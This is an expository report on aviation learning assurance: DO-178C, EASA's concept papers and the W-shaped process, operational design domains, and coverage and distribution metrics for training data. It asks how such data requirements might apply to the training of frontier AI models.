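# Aviation learning assurance and the regulation of frontier model training data

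## How aviation approves software and why learned systems needed different rules

Learning assurance is planned evidence that a system trained on data performs as intended and generalises within declared conditions. The term comes from civil aviation, where regulators are working out how to approve aircraft and air traffic equipment that contain neural networks. Much of the evidence concerns the training data. A developer must declare the conditions in which the system will operate, then show that the data cover those conditions, match what the system will encounter in service and can be traced to a known source.

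Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time, also depend on training data for nearly everything they can do. Regulators and researchers have written very little on whether aviation's data requirements could bind their developers. Aviation came to regulate data because of a problem with testing.

### What testing cannot show

Safety rules for airliners sort failures by their consequences. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which engineers read as less than one occurrence in a billion flight hours. Suppose a manufacturer wants to demonstrate that figure for a flight control program simply by running it and waiting. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the run must be so long that a program failing at exactly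 that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it clean:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on ten thousand computers running day and night. A single failure invalidates the run, and because the repaired program is a different program, testing strictly has to start again from zero. The test inputs also have to occur in the same proportions as in service, including rare combinations that nobody has thought of.

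Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the obvious ways to avoid impractical amounts of testing. The most tempting is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote on each output. If the versions failed independently, the combined system would be very reliable even if each version were only modestly reliable. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, and proving independence to the necessary precision would take as much testing as measuring the system's reliability directly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explained that if an observer with no other knowledge of a program sees it run for a thousand hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another thousand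 without failing.

So aviation authorities look at how a developer built the software as well as how the software performs in tests, an approach usually called process assurance. This approach has a weakness too, since nobody has established what failure rate a given process produces. The case for it is that careful, documented work removes errors that tests would miss and gives an inspector something to examine.

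### Requirements, code and assurance levels

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011, but it isn't a law. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) each recognise it as a means of compliance, a method that a regulator accepts for showing that a requirement is met.

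Before programmers write any code, engineers assess what would happen if the function failed. This assessment sets the assurance level, which determines how much evidence the regulator will want. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, and the levels run down through hazardous (B), major (C) and minor (D) to no safety effect (E). DO-178C has 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must also do more of the checks.

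The core of the method is tracing. For example, software may have to sound a warning when an aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers assign that task to the software. Programmers restate it as a high-level requirement, then break it into low-level requirements precise enough to code from, specifying the altitude sensor, the threshold, and how many seconds the condition must last. Then they write the code. At each stage they record which higher-level item justifies each new item. A reviewer can start with a requirement and find its code and tests, or start with a line of code and find the reason for it. Code that traces to no requirement is a defect in the evidence, because either someone forgot to write the requirement down or the code should not be there.

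Testers write tests from the requirements and measure coverage, which is the share of the program that the tests exercise. Level C requires the tests to run every statement. Level B also requires them to produce every outcome of every decision, and Level A also requires them to show that each condition inside a decision can change the result by itself. Code that no requirement-based test reaches may contain behaviour that nobody asked for. Aviation uses tracing and coverage together to look for such unintended functions, and both methods assume that a human wrote the program for stated reasons.

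### What happens when the program comes from data

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that an algorithm adjusts during training. The code that applies the weights is ordinary software that an engineer can trace to its requirements, but the same code could find runways or recognise cats, depending on the weights. An engineer can't trace an individual weight to a requirement in this way.

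Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, list where the old method fails. The intended behaviour emerges from training instead of from written "shall" statements. Trace links stop at the weights because people can't read them. Coverage is no longer a meaningful measure, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test case can score 100%. In slides from SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the standards committee describes the same gap. Conventional source code traces to functional requirements, but a machine-produced low-level design does not trace directly to functional needs. The committee had set out the problem in a 2021 report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis of why the existing standards could not be reliably applied to AI.

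When a system's design is no longer written in its code, the training data serve as much of its specification. A requirement might read "detect a runway at three kilometres in light rain", but what the network learns about light rain depends on the pictures of light rain in the training set. An error or gap in those pictures is therefore a design error that no review of source code will find, which is why aviation regulators now write rules about data. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors, treats the model's behaviour as inseparable from the data and the learning process behind it.

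### The W-shaped process

Engineers draw conventional software development as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right arm runs back up through tests, each of which checks the work opposite it. In a 2019–2020 project, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight software, added a second V inside the first for the learning process. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) recounts that history and lists the steps. The detailed objectives come from EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The steps for a developer, whom the regulator calls an "applicant", are roughly as follows, with those mainly about data marked.

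1. Requirements (data step). The developer turns the aircraft's needs into requirements for the learned component and declares its operational design domain (ODD), the operating parameters, with their ranges and dependencies, that the component must handle. For a camera that finds runways these might include distance, approach angle, light and weather. The developer also writes data quality requirements (DQRs), the properties that the data must have, such as accuracy, known origin, protection against corruption and coverage of the ODD. Subject experts review the ODD.

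2. Data management (data step). The developer collects data to suit the ODD, labels and cleans them, and divides them into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set to hold back for later. Checks against the DQRs accompany every operation.

3. Learning process management. Before training starts, the developer writes down the model's architecture, the learning algorithm, the error measure, the hardware and software, and the performance to expect on each data set. The developer must also confirm that the system will not go on learning in service, because EASA does not yet accept systems that do.

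4. Model training. The algorithm adjusts the weights on the training set. The developer scores the result on the validation set and tries other settings until performance is good enough, keeping the training curves and evidence that the process is reproducible.

5. Learning process verification. Now the test set comes out. The developer measures performance on it, then probes the model with sensor noise, rare cases, inputs from outside the ODD and inputs that an adversary might choose. A bad result sends the developer back to the data or the training settings. Going back can invalidate the test set, in which case the developer needs a fresh, independent one.

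6. Model implementation. Engineers convert the trained model to run on the aircraft's own computer, which may mean a different file format or coarser arithmetic, and show that the conversion has left the model's behaviour intact. Conventional software and hardware standards apply here.

7. Verification and integration of the inference model, the version that will fly. The developer repeats the tests on the target hardware, connected to the real sensors.

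8. Independent data and learning verification (data step). This is a check on the checking. The developer reassesses the ODD, confirms that all three data sets meet their requirements and confirms that the test set covers the whole ODD.

9. Requirements verification. The assembled component goes back up the outer V, and the developer verifies each original requirement by conventional methods.

In practice, developers repeat the early steps many times, keeping the data sets and the tools that transformed them under version control throughout, as a software team does with code. Issue 02 also requires developers who take an already trained model from someone else to analyse and deactivate the functions that the application will not use.

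The hardest demand in the sequence is probably the objective, in step 3, to state in numbers how far performance in service could fall short of performance in development. EASA defines this generalisation gap as G = |E_out − E_in|, where E_in is the error on the training data and E_out the expected error in operation. The developer has to show that G stays below some tolerance ε with probability above 1 − δ. A classical result gives, for n training examples and a family of models with complexity d (its "VC dimension"):

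G < √[ (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ]

A hypothetical family of small networks with d of one million, trained on 100 million examples, gets a guarantee of about 0.23 at 95% confidence. This means the error in service could be 23 percentage points worse than in training, which makes the guarantee useless for approval. Even with ten billion examples, the gap could be about 3 points. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large models without an unreasonable amount of data, and points to an alternative that uses a large separate test set and does not depend on the model's complexity. By the standard formula, about 18,500 independent test examples are enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, whatever the size of the model. This helps a good deal if the examples come from the conditions of service, but that precision is still far from one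 in a billion, so the old problem with testing remains.

For now, EASA keeps learned components out of the most critical roles. Issue 02 allows supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer, only below Levels A and B. It allows unsupervised learning, in which examples come without answers, only at Level D. Developers may not justify a lower level for a learned component by pointing to other parts of the system that protect against its failure.

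### What is binding in December 2026

As far as the public record shows, no aviation rule written specifically for machine learning is in force yet. The general safety rules and the accepted guidance for conventional software still apply to any aircraft with a neural network on board. The material specific to machine learning consists of guidance, proposals and drafts.

Concept Paper Issue 02, from March 2024, is guidance, and EASA states that it is neither definitive nor detailed. However, EASA can write the paper's objectives into the special conditions or review items for a particular certification project, and the applicant must then meet them to get approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency has already done this with several manufacturers.

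The formal rules are still proposals. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) describes it as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet responded to them on 10 September. A second proposal, to apply the general framework to particular domains of aviation, was still to come.

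Meanwhile, the guidance has moved ahead of the rules. EASA (2026) published proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It extends the framework to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. As a consultation draft, it has less standing than Issue 02.

An industry standard now being drafted should eventually do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary code. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering society, is writing it as ED-324/ARP6983. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, when EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited outside review, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December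 2026. Even after publication, the standard will not be binding until regulators recognise it. The first issue covers only supervised learning that stops before deployment and, for airborne systems, only Level C and below.

### The FAA's application-by-application route

EASA writes general guidance before it approves applications. The American regulator, the FAA, instead takes individual applications through its existing rules and works out what evidence each one needs. When the rules do not cover a point, the agency and the applicant settle how to handle it in a document called an issue paper. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles for this work, such as starting with low-risk functions and approving "learned" systems before "learning" ones, but it does not prescribe detailed certification rules.

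The best-documented case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needed too much computing power. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its ODD and the training data, an account of how the company had gathered and curated the data, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA approved as an issue paper. Bezzecchi and two colleagues, one of whom, Darren Cofer, works for Collins, call it a valuable pathfinder. It was also a very favorable case, because the function is Level D, the pilot makes the decision, and engineers can use a conventional algorithm to compute a reference answer to compare with the network's.

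The FAA also objects to the substance of the draft standard, which it thinks focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the deployed system, including precision, expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and confidence in the output. That seems right for a low-stakes advisory tool, because tests can measure a failure rate of one in a thousand. The objection weakens as the stakes rise, because the number of failure-free trials needed becomes impractical. The FAA's list also includes data completeness, so applicants would still need evidence about their data under the American approach.

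### How developers train a frontier model

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. Developers gather text from web crawls, code repositories, books and scientific papers, often with images and audio, then filter it and remove duplicates. They split the text into tokens, fragments averaging roughly three-quarters of an English word. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, training minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole corpus. Nobody labels the examples, because the next token in the text serves as the correct answer. Under EASA's definitions, this seems closer to unsupervised than to supervised learning, but that is an inference because Issue 02 does not discuss pretraining.

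Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 15.6 trillion training tokens for its largest model, and Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports about 36 trillion. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish a count. A person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need around 200,000 years to get through 36 trillion tokens, so any review of a corpus that size has to rely on sampling or software.

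A pretrained model continues text but is a poor assistant, so developers use post-training to shape how it behaves. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good responses. They may then have people or other models compare pairs of answers, and adjust the model to give answers more like the preferred ones.

Much of the remaining training is now reinforcement learning. The developer supplies tasks and a way of scoring attempts, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming job with tests to pass. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model therefore learns largely from text it produces during training. Aviation's sequence assumes that a developer can finish and check a data set before training on it, but in reinforcement learning only the tasks, environments and scoring rules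 exist in advance. The ED-324 committee has left reinforcement learning for a later issue of its standard, and EUROCAE's report on how far the current draft falls short of covering it is due in mid-2027.

Synthetic data make the distinction even less clear. Alibaba's team used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code for Qwen3's pretraining, so part of that corpus came directly from models that had their own training corpora.

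## Defining the conditions that the training data must cover

Judging whether a data set is complete or representative requires a definition of what it should cover, which in aviation is the ODD. EASA counts a data set as complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and as representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs the application will receive. Developers must collect and prepare the data in line with the ODD. The DQRs on accuracy, resolution, integrity, origin and timeliness apply to each type of data that represents an ODD parameter.

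Data set independence is the data requirement that depends least on the operational design domain (ODD). EASA defines two data sets as independent if they share no data and have a certain level of statistical independence. A developer can look for shared images without knowing what the system is for. But the test set must also cover the ODD, so independence alone isn't enough. If the ODD omits a condition, the data can omit it too and still pass every check.

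### From the whole system to the learned component

The developer begins with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, for which tasks and in what scenarios, including those in which it performs badly. The developer then uses this to define an operational domain (OD), the conditions in which the complete system should work. Manufacturers of large aircraft already have to identify foreseeable operating and environmental conditions, including emergencies. EASA considers this practice too informal for AI, so it now requires a formal OD.

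Under objective DA-02 of Issue 02, the developer captures the requirements for the learned component, which cover safety, information security, functions, operation and interfaces. The operational requirements include monitoring the ODD in service and detecting inputs that differ from the training distribution. Under DA-03, the developer defines the ODD's parameters and traces each one to its counterpart in the OD, where one exists. For example, the OD might describe the aircraft's operating conditions in terms of haze and turbulence, but a neural network receives pixels, so its ODD may also need parameters for brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.

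Each parameter has a range and a distribution. The ODD's range can be narrower than the OD's, for example if the aircraft will fly in heavy rain but the network performs well only in light rain. In exceptional cases it can be wider, if the extra conditions improve the model's performance. Ranges can also depend on one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a landing system accepts approach slopes between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees. The aircraft's height h then depends on its distance d from the runway and the slope γ:

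h = d × tan γ

At 3 km the height should be between 131 and 183 metres, and at 1 km between 44 and 61 metres. A developer who listed height and distance as independent ranges would include an aircraft 183 metres up at 1 km, on a slope of about 10 degrees, and would then have to find data for an approach the system was never meant to guide.

EASA also expects developers to sort data points by how they relate to the ODD. The examples below are hypothetical.

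| Term | Meaning | Example for a runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal data | Ordinary points inside the ODD | A midday approach in clear weather |
| Edge case | One parameter has a rare value | The sun is very low |
| Corner case | Two or more parameters have rare values together | The sun is very low and the aircraft is far off the centreline |
| Infeasible corner case | A rare combination outside the intended function | The 10-degree approach above |
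| Outlier | At least one parameter is out of range | A night approach to a daytime-only system |
| Inlier | An error that looks like a valid value | A distance of 2,000 feet, stored as 2,000 metres |
| Novelty | Every listed parameter is in range, but a missing parameter would have excluded the point | A clear morning after snow, with a white runway |

Novelties are the most troublesome because they reveal a fault in the ODD itself. Software can flag an outlier by comparing it with the declared ranges, but a novelty falls within those ranges, so the developer has to notice it some other way, analyse it and revise the ODD.

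Validation under DA-07 therefore relies heavily on experts in the aircraft system and in the learned component, who review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies. They also review conditions that are easier to name than to measure, such as weather or the time of year, and check that the ODD remains consistent with what the component is supposed to do. They can catch a forgotten parameter if one of them thinks of it.

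EASA sets these objectives without specifying how to write an ODD. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose a five-step method: write the concept of operations, define the OD in a table, break the system into functions to find those that need learning, derive the ODD, and use it to help choose the network's inputs. They tried the method on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a large store of precalculated advice. The resulting ODD was more detailed than others written for the same use. The added detail is useful, but it also means that two competent teams can declare quite different domains for the same function and so face different data requirements.

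### A runway camera, from concept to data

EASA's most complete published example is probably the visual landing system that Daedalean designed for small private aircraft. A camera on the nose looks for runways. The pilot selects a runway, or the system takes it from the flight plan, and during the final descent the system displays how far the aircraft is from the correct path, sideways and vertically. The system only displays information, and the pilot flies the aircraft. The concept of operations limits the system to hard-surface runways, in daylight and in weather clear enough for visual flight.

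In EASA's account, engineers then use neural networks to find the runway in an image and compute its geometry. Conventional software handles most of the rest, including tracking the runway between frames and smoothing the estimated position. The ODD therefore has to describe the networks' input, a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. With 256 levels for each of three colours, there are about 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible images. No data set could cover them, and almost all of them are meaningless noise.

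The OD has six main parameters: altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The ODD adds at least brightness and contrast, because they affect the camera's image. The developer can then plan flights to collect images across these parameters, and reviewers can look for gaps. People mark the four corners of the runway in every image, and their work is checked by manual review and statistical sampling. The developer divides the images by runway and landing so that the network has to handle runways it did not see in training. Before training, the developer reviews the parameters against the requirements and then uses a statistical detector to help judge whether the data match the intended conditions.

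The ODD remains in use after approval. The system monitors the characteristics of its input images to determine whether to enable its output, and it can signal the pilot to abandon a landing. The developer can use recorded inputs to check whether the distribution in service matches the one assumed during design. Comparing the output with GPS, or with a radio landing system where the airport has one, reveals errors that the image statistics would not show.

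The published example, however, is a demonstration. EASA names the parameters without giving their ranges or distributions, and acknowledges that the projects behind the example did not explicitly capture the complete requirements for the component or its data that a real assessment would capture. "Weather" also covers many different conditions. The rules for visual flight set minimum visibility and distance from cloud, but a flight can meet both minimums while the sun reflects off a wet runway. The example doesn't establish whether eight parameters are enough, which a regulator would have to decide.

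### What takes the place of tracing to code

EASA acknowledges that breaking requirements down step by step, as engineers do for conventional systems, may not fully describe how a learned system behaves. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports that EASA calls the OD and ODD a "proxy" for traceability. A reviewer checks whether an output arose within the declared conditions instead of looking for the rule that produced it.

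Suppose the landing system misplaces a runway on a hazy evening. An investigator compares the haze and light with the ODD. If the conditions were outside it, the monitor is at fault because it should have disabled the output. Otherwise, the investigator checks how many training images came from similar conditions and how the network performed when tested in them. Too few images would point to a gap in the data. If there were plenty of images and the test results were good, the ODD may lack a parameter.

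This method can find faults, but it is weaker than the one it replaces because the ODD records where a system should work, not how it works. In conventional software, a line of code with no requirement behind it is easy to spot. A network that locates runways partly by the car parks beside them has no such line, and it will pass its tests if the airports in the test set have similar car parks.

### When the data come before the domain

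Developers rarely finish an ODD before they have seen any data, and EASA expects them to refine it as training proceeds. They may restrict its ranges to the area where the model performs as required, and may stop refining once the model reaches certain performance targets. EASA expects even more iteration for unsupervised learning, because there are no labels to help identify the parameters. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) contrasts its data-centric approach with the scenarios that engineers use for self-driving cars, and proposes dimensions along which a developer can state each parameter explicitly.

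Describing a domain in terms of data is reasonable, but deriving it from a finished data set is riskier. A developer could record the lowest and highest value of every parameter in the data and declare those ranges to be the ODD. More generally, if the developer defines the ODD as whatever region the data set D occupies, then D covers the ODD no matter what D contains, and meeting the completeness requirement proves nothing.

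Aviation can avoid this problem because the OD is defined separately, from the flights that people intend to make. If the images contain no rain, the developer may leave rain out of the ODD, but the aircraft will still fly in it. Comparing the OD with the ODD exposes the gap. Either the system must then detect rain and withdraw its guidance, or the operating instructions must forbid its use in rain. Both restrictions make the product less useful, so the developer has a reason to collect the missing images. Adjusting the ODD to fit the data is legitimate as long as the OD is set independently and the two can still be compared.

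Frontier developers gather pretraining data for a very wide range of uses, many of which nobody has thought of yet. A developer could declare that its model is intended for text resembling the training corpus, which would make the corpus complete by definition. For a coverage requirement to have any force, a regulator would need a domain defined independently of the corpus.

### Where EASA puts general-purpose AI

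Issue 02 lists generative AI based on large language models in EASA's broad map of techniques, under hybrid AI, which combines learning with other methods. But its technical guidance covers only more conventional machine learning. According to mefby, proposed Issue 03 covers "artificial narrow intelligence", meaning systems for specific jobs in defined contexts, and places artificial general intelligence outside what regulators can currently certify. The proposal explicitly includes large language models and lets developers use off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on how critical the function may be and careful evaluation of performance.

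EASA's announcement of the draft does not mention language models, but in its paper for the Asian and Pacific aviation directors, EASA lists them among the "emerging technologies" for discussion at its September 2026 conference. So EASA is preparing for language models but is some way from a settled method for approving them.

It makes sense for EASA to exclude general intelligence but admit language models if it approves functions rather than models. A language model that helps a pilot with radio calls has a specific function, even if the same model can also do unrelated tasks. This reading is an inference, but it fits the rest of the framework, where the developer starts from an operation and works down to the component. It leaves open what domain a frontier model could have before anyone has built it into a product.

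### Three candidate domains for a frontier model

The candidates here are inferences from EASA's definitions, and none comes from an aviation source.

**The developer's permitted uses.** This would be the easiest domain to declare because frontier developers already publish usage policies. But those policies mostly list what users may not do, and an ODD has to describe what the system is for. A developer could try to describe that with parameters such as language, subject, type of task, length of input and the user's expertise. With 20 languages, 50 subjects, 30 tasks, 10 lengths and 5 levels of expertise, there would be 1.5 million combinations. A corpus of 36 trillion tokens, like Qwen3's, would average 24 million tokens per combination, though some combinations would have almost none. The main obstacle is that nobody has shown that a model's important failures depend on these five parameters.

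Whether a use is permitted also depends on the user's intent, which the input may not reveal. A parent and a poisoner can ask in identical words which household chemicals are dangerous together. A monitor that compares inputs with the ODD would have to treat both questions as inside it or both as outside. A domain limited to permitted uses also excludes misuse, although misuse is foreseeable. Aviation's foreseeable conditions include abnormal and emergency ones, so by analogy the OD of a frontier model should include use by people who ignore the policy.

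**A separate ODD for each product** is closest to EASA's approach. One of EASA's use cases is a voice-recognition system that listens to air traffic control and suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to confirm. Its ODD could include radio noise, standard phrases, speaking speed and accent. EASA gives accents as an example of the diversity that representative language data should reflect. Experts could review such a list, and the product's maker could collect test recordings that match it.

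The maker could also choose data for any further training to suit the ODD. But if the system used a frontier model, the model's developer would have finished pretraining before the product existed, and the product's maker generally couldn't inspect the corpus. The ODD would therefore govern only the last and smallest part of the training data. It also wouldn't cover abilities the product doesn't need. Issue 02 expects a developer who adopts an existing model to deactivate unused functions, but this is hard to imagine for a language model, whose abilities share the same weights. A general-purpose assistant's ODD would be hardly narrower than its permitted uses, so the same problems would return.

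A regulator could instead require an ODD for one hazard area, such as help with attacks on industrial control systems. The parameters might include the type of equipment, the stage of the attack, the language, the level of technical detail, the tools available to the model, and whether the user makes the request all at once or spreads it over several conversations. Security specialists could review these parameters much as aviation experts review an ODD under DA-07. The developer would then have to show that safety training and tests covered the declared conditions.

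The landing system's ODD marks out where an ability must work, while a hazard ODD would mark out where a dangerous ability must be absent or under control. Specialists can define a hazard ODD from what they know about attacks, without looking at the corpus first, so the requirement need not be circular. But representativeness becomes difficult to achieve because attackers, unlike the weather, adapt to exploit gaps in a data set. They look for requests that the developer did not anticipate, and the distribution of requests changes as they learn.

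A hazard ODD also leaves out any danger nobody has listed, as well as general abilities, such as planning and programming, that contribute to many dangers. A detailed version might also be too useful to attackers to publish. But it is the most workable of the three for a frontier model, because experts can define its boundaries independently of the data and a developer can apply it before any product exists. A regulator would need several such domains and would have to add to them as new hazards were discovered.

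## Measuring completeness and representativeness

Once a developer has declared a domain, EASA asks for two checks of the data against it. Objective DM-07 requires the developer to verify the training, validation and test sets against the DQRs throughout data management. Near the end of that process, DM-08 has the developer reassess the ODD and confirm that the test set covers all of it with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA doesn't specify that level. It lists "anticipated" means of compliance, which are methods it expects to accept, and leaves the applicant to choose among them and defend the result.

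A data set can be complete but not representative, or the reverse. Suppose haze occurs on one approach in five. A set of 10,000 runway images that includes ten hazy ones covers both hazy and clear conditions, so it is complete at a coarse level, but it badly underrepresents haze. A random sample of a year's flights would have about the right proportion of hazy approaches but might include no approach into a low sun with a strong crosswind.

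### Counting the cells of a domain

To measure completeness, EASA suggests dividing the domain into hypercubes, which are boxes with one dimension for each parameter. For the runway camera, one box might hold approaches from 2 to 2.5 kilometres out, at a height of 100 to 130 metres, in the early morning, in light rain. The developer counts the images in each box and looks for empty ones. If the boxes are wide, the count misses gaps inside them, but dividing each parameter more finely quickly increases the number of boxes.

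Dividing each of six parameters into ten ranges gives one million boxes. If a million images were each equally likely to land in any box, about 37% of the boxes would still be empty, and filling every box would take around 14 million images in total. Real flights cluster around ordinary conditions, so the number needed would be far higher.

EASA asks for something lighter in objective LM-16, for tests of the trained model. The developer evaluates performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". In software testing, pairwise coverage means that every value of one parameter appears at least once with every value of each other parameter. Six parameters with 10 values each form 15 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, or 1,500 in total. One test case covers 15 of these combinations, so a well-designed set needs at most 121 tests to cover them all.

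This approach needs fewer tests because it ignores combinations of three or more values. This example has 20,000 possible triples of values, and 121 tests can cover at most 2,420 of them, or 12%. The tests would probably miss a fault that appears only when haze, a low sun and a steep approach occur together.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, took the stricter route and required every relevant box to contain at least one data point. They worked on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its state has five variables: the altitude difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the two are closest, and the system's previous advice. Dividing these finely gives

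100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 boxes

The team then cut this number in two stages. In their simulations the other aircraft always flew level, so its vertical speed needed only one division. They also set aside the previous advice, because it serves to stop the system changing its mind too often and doesn't describe the encounter. This left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 boxes. Next they used physics to remove encounters that could not end in a near-collision. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can close about 53 feet of altitude per second, so with τ seconds left the largest difference that still matters is

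h_max = 100 + 53.3 τ feet, up to the ODD's limit of 1,500 feet

Ten seconds out, that is 633 feet. After the team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart, 76,416 boxes remained.

The team had 1.97 million rows of simulation data from earlier projects. These rows occupied 6,455 of the 192,000 boxes (3.36%), and only 2,001 of the 76,416 relevant ones (2.62%). More than two-thirds of the occupied boxes were ones the team considered irrelevant to safety. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so a low score was to be expected, but the result is a good warning against treating the size of a data set as evidence of completeness. The method also lists the empty boxes, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

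The reduction from 55 million boxes is more questionable than the physics. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed limits the domain to encounters with aircraft in level flight, but real traffic also climbs and descends. The network's advice can also depend on its previous advice, so the network may respond differently in the same box if the previous instruction changes. Stefani and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and say that a filled box shows only that a test took place there, because the model may have given the wrong answer.

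### Comparing distributions

For representativeness, the developer needs a target distribution for each parameter and a way to measure how far the data depart from it. EASA names several standard goodness-of-fit tests for simple parameters such as altitude or image brightness. The chi-squared test, for instance, divides the parameter's range into bins and compares the number of data points in each with the number expected:

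χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

A large χ² value means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. With very large data sets, however, the test rejects almost everything. Suppose ten bins should each hold 10% of the data, but five hold 10.1% and five hold 9.9%. This trivial mismatch adds 0.0001 × n to χ², where n is the number of data points. At 10,000 points it adds 1, far below the usual cutoff of 16.9 for ten bins, but at 1.97 million it adds 197, so the data fail the test.

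Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, met this problem with 1.97 million rows for each of two collision-avoidance systems. The chi-squared test rejected even a parameter whose distribution was almost exactly right. (The rows also come from successive moments of the same simulated flights, so they are not independent, as the test assumes.) The team turned to two measures of how large a difference is. Cramér's V is √(χ²/n), which removes the effect of sample size. In the example above it is about 0.01, however many points there are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

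D = Σ P(x) · ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

where P is the target share of each bin and Q the observed share. It is zero when the two match, and it grows quickly when bins that should hold data are nearly empty. Neither EASA nor anyone else has set official limits, so the team proposed its own, with a KL divergence below 0.05 counting as excellent and 0.5 or more as a fail.

| Parameter | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
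|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002, excellent | 0.0013, excellent |
| Relative altitude (vertical system) | 89.65% | 1.0382, fail | 0.1682, good |
| Distance to the other aircraft (horizontal system) | 100% | 0.0236, excellent | 0.0212, excellent |
| Relative heading (horizontal system) | 95.29% | 1.1599, fail | 0.5563, fail |

The altitude data fill nearly nine-tenths of the bins but still fail on KL divergence, because most of the values lie within 500 feet of zero while the target spreads out to 2,800 feet. But the target was an assumption based on expert knowledge. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters concentrate at small altitude differences, so the mismatch may be due to the target as much as the data. They recommend taking targets from operational records where these exist, then from simulations, then from physical reasoning,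 and last from experts.

The published values for V and KL divergence are also inconsistent under the formula above. For the distance parameter, a V of 0.0212 would limit the KL divergence to less than 0.001, but the table lists 0.0236. The figures become consistent if the team also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one, as their discussion seems to describe. Without that extra division, the V for altitude would be about 1.7, a clear fail. This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, but it matters to anyone writing such a threshold into a rule, because the choice of formula can change a result from "good" to "fail".

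Images need other methods because a few parameters can't describe them. EASA points out, for example, that nobody can codify every possible background. One option is a distribution discriminator, a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. The developer checks that the function gives high values for data known to belong and low values for data known not to. This is easy to test because the data needs no labels. However, the developer can only test the function on the kinds of outside data that someone has thought to collect, so a function that correctly rejects night-time and snowy images may still accept images with smoke.

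### What MLEAP tested

EASA's main attempt to find out which methods work was a research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), which ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out, and their conclusions do not bind EASA. The team found more than 80 methods and selected about 20 for testing, according to slides for a stakeholder meeting (EASA, 2024). It practised on handwritten digits, plant photographs and voice recordings, then moved on to three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control radio, detecting damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

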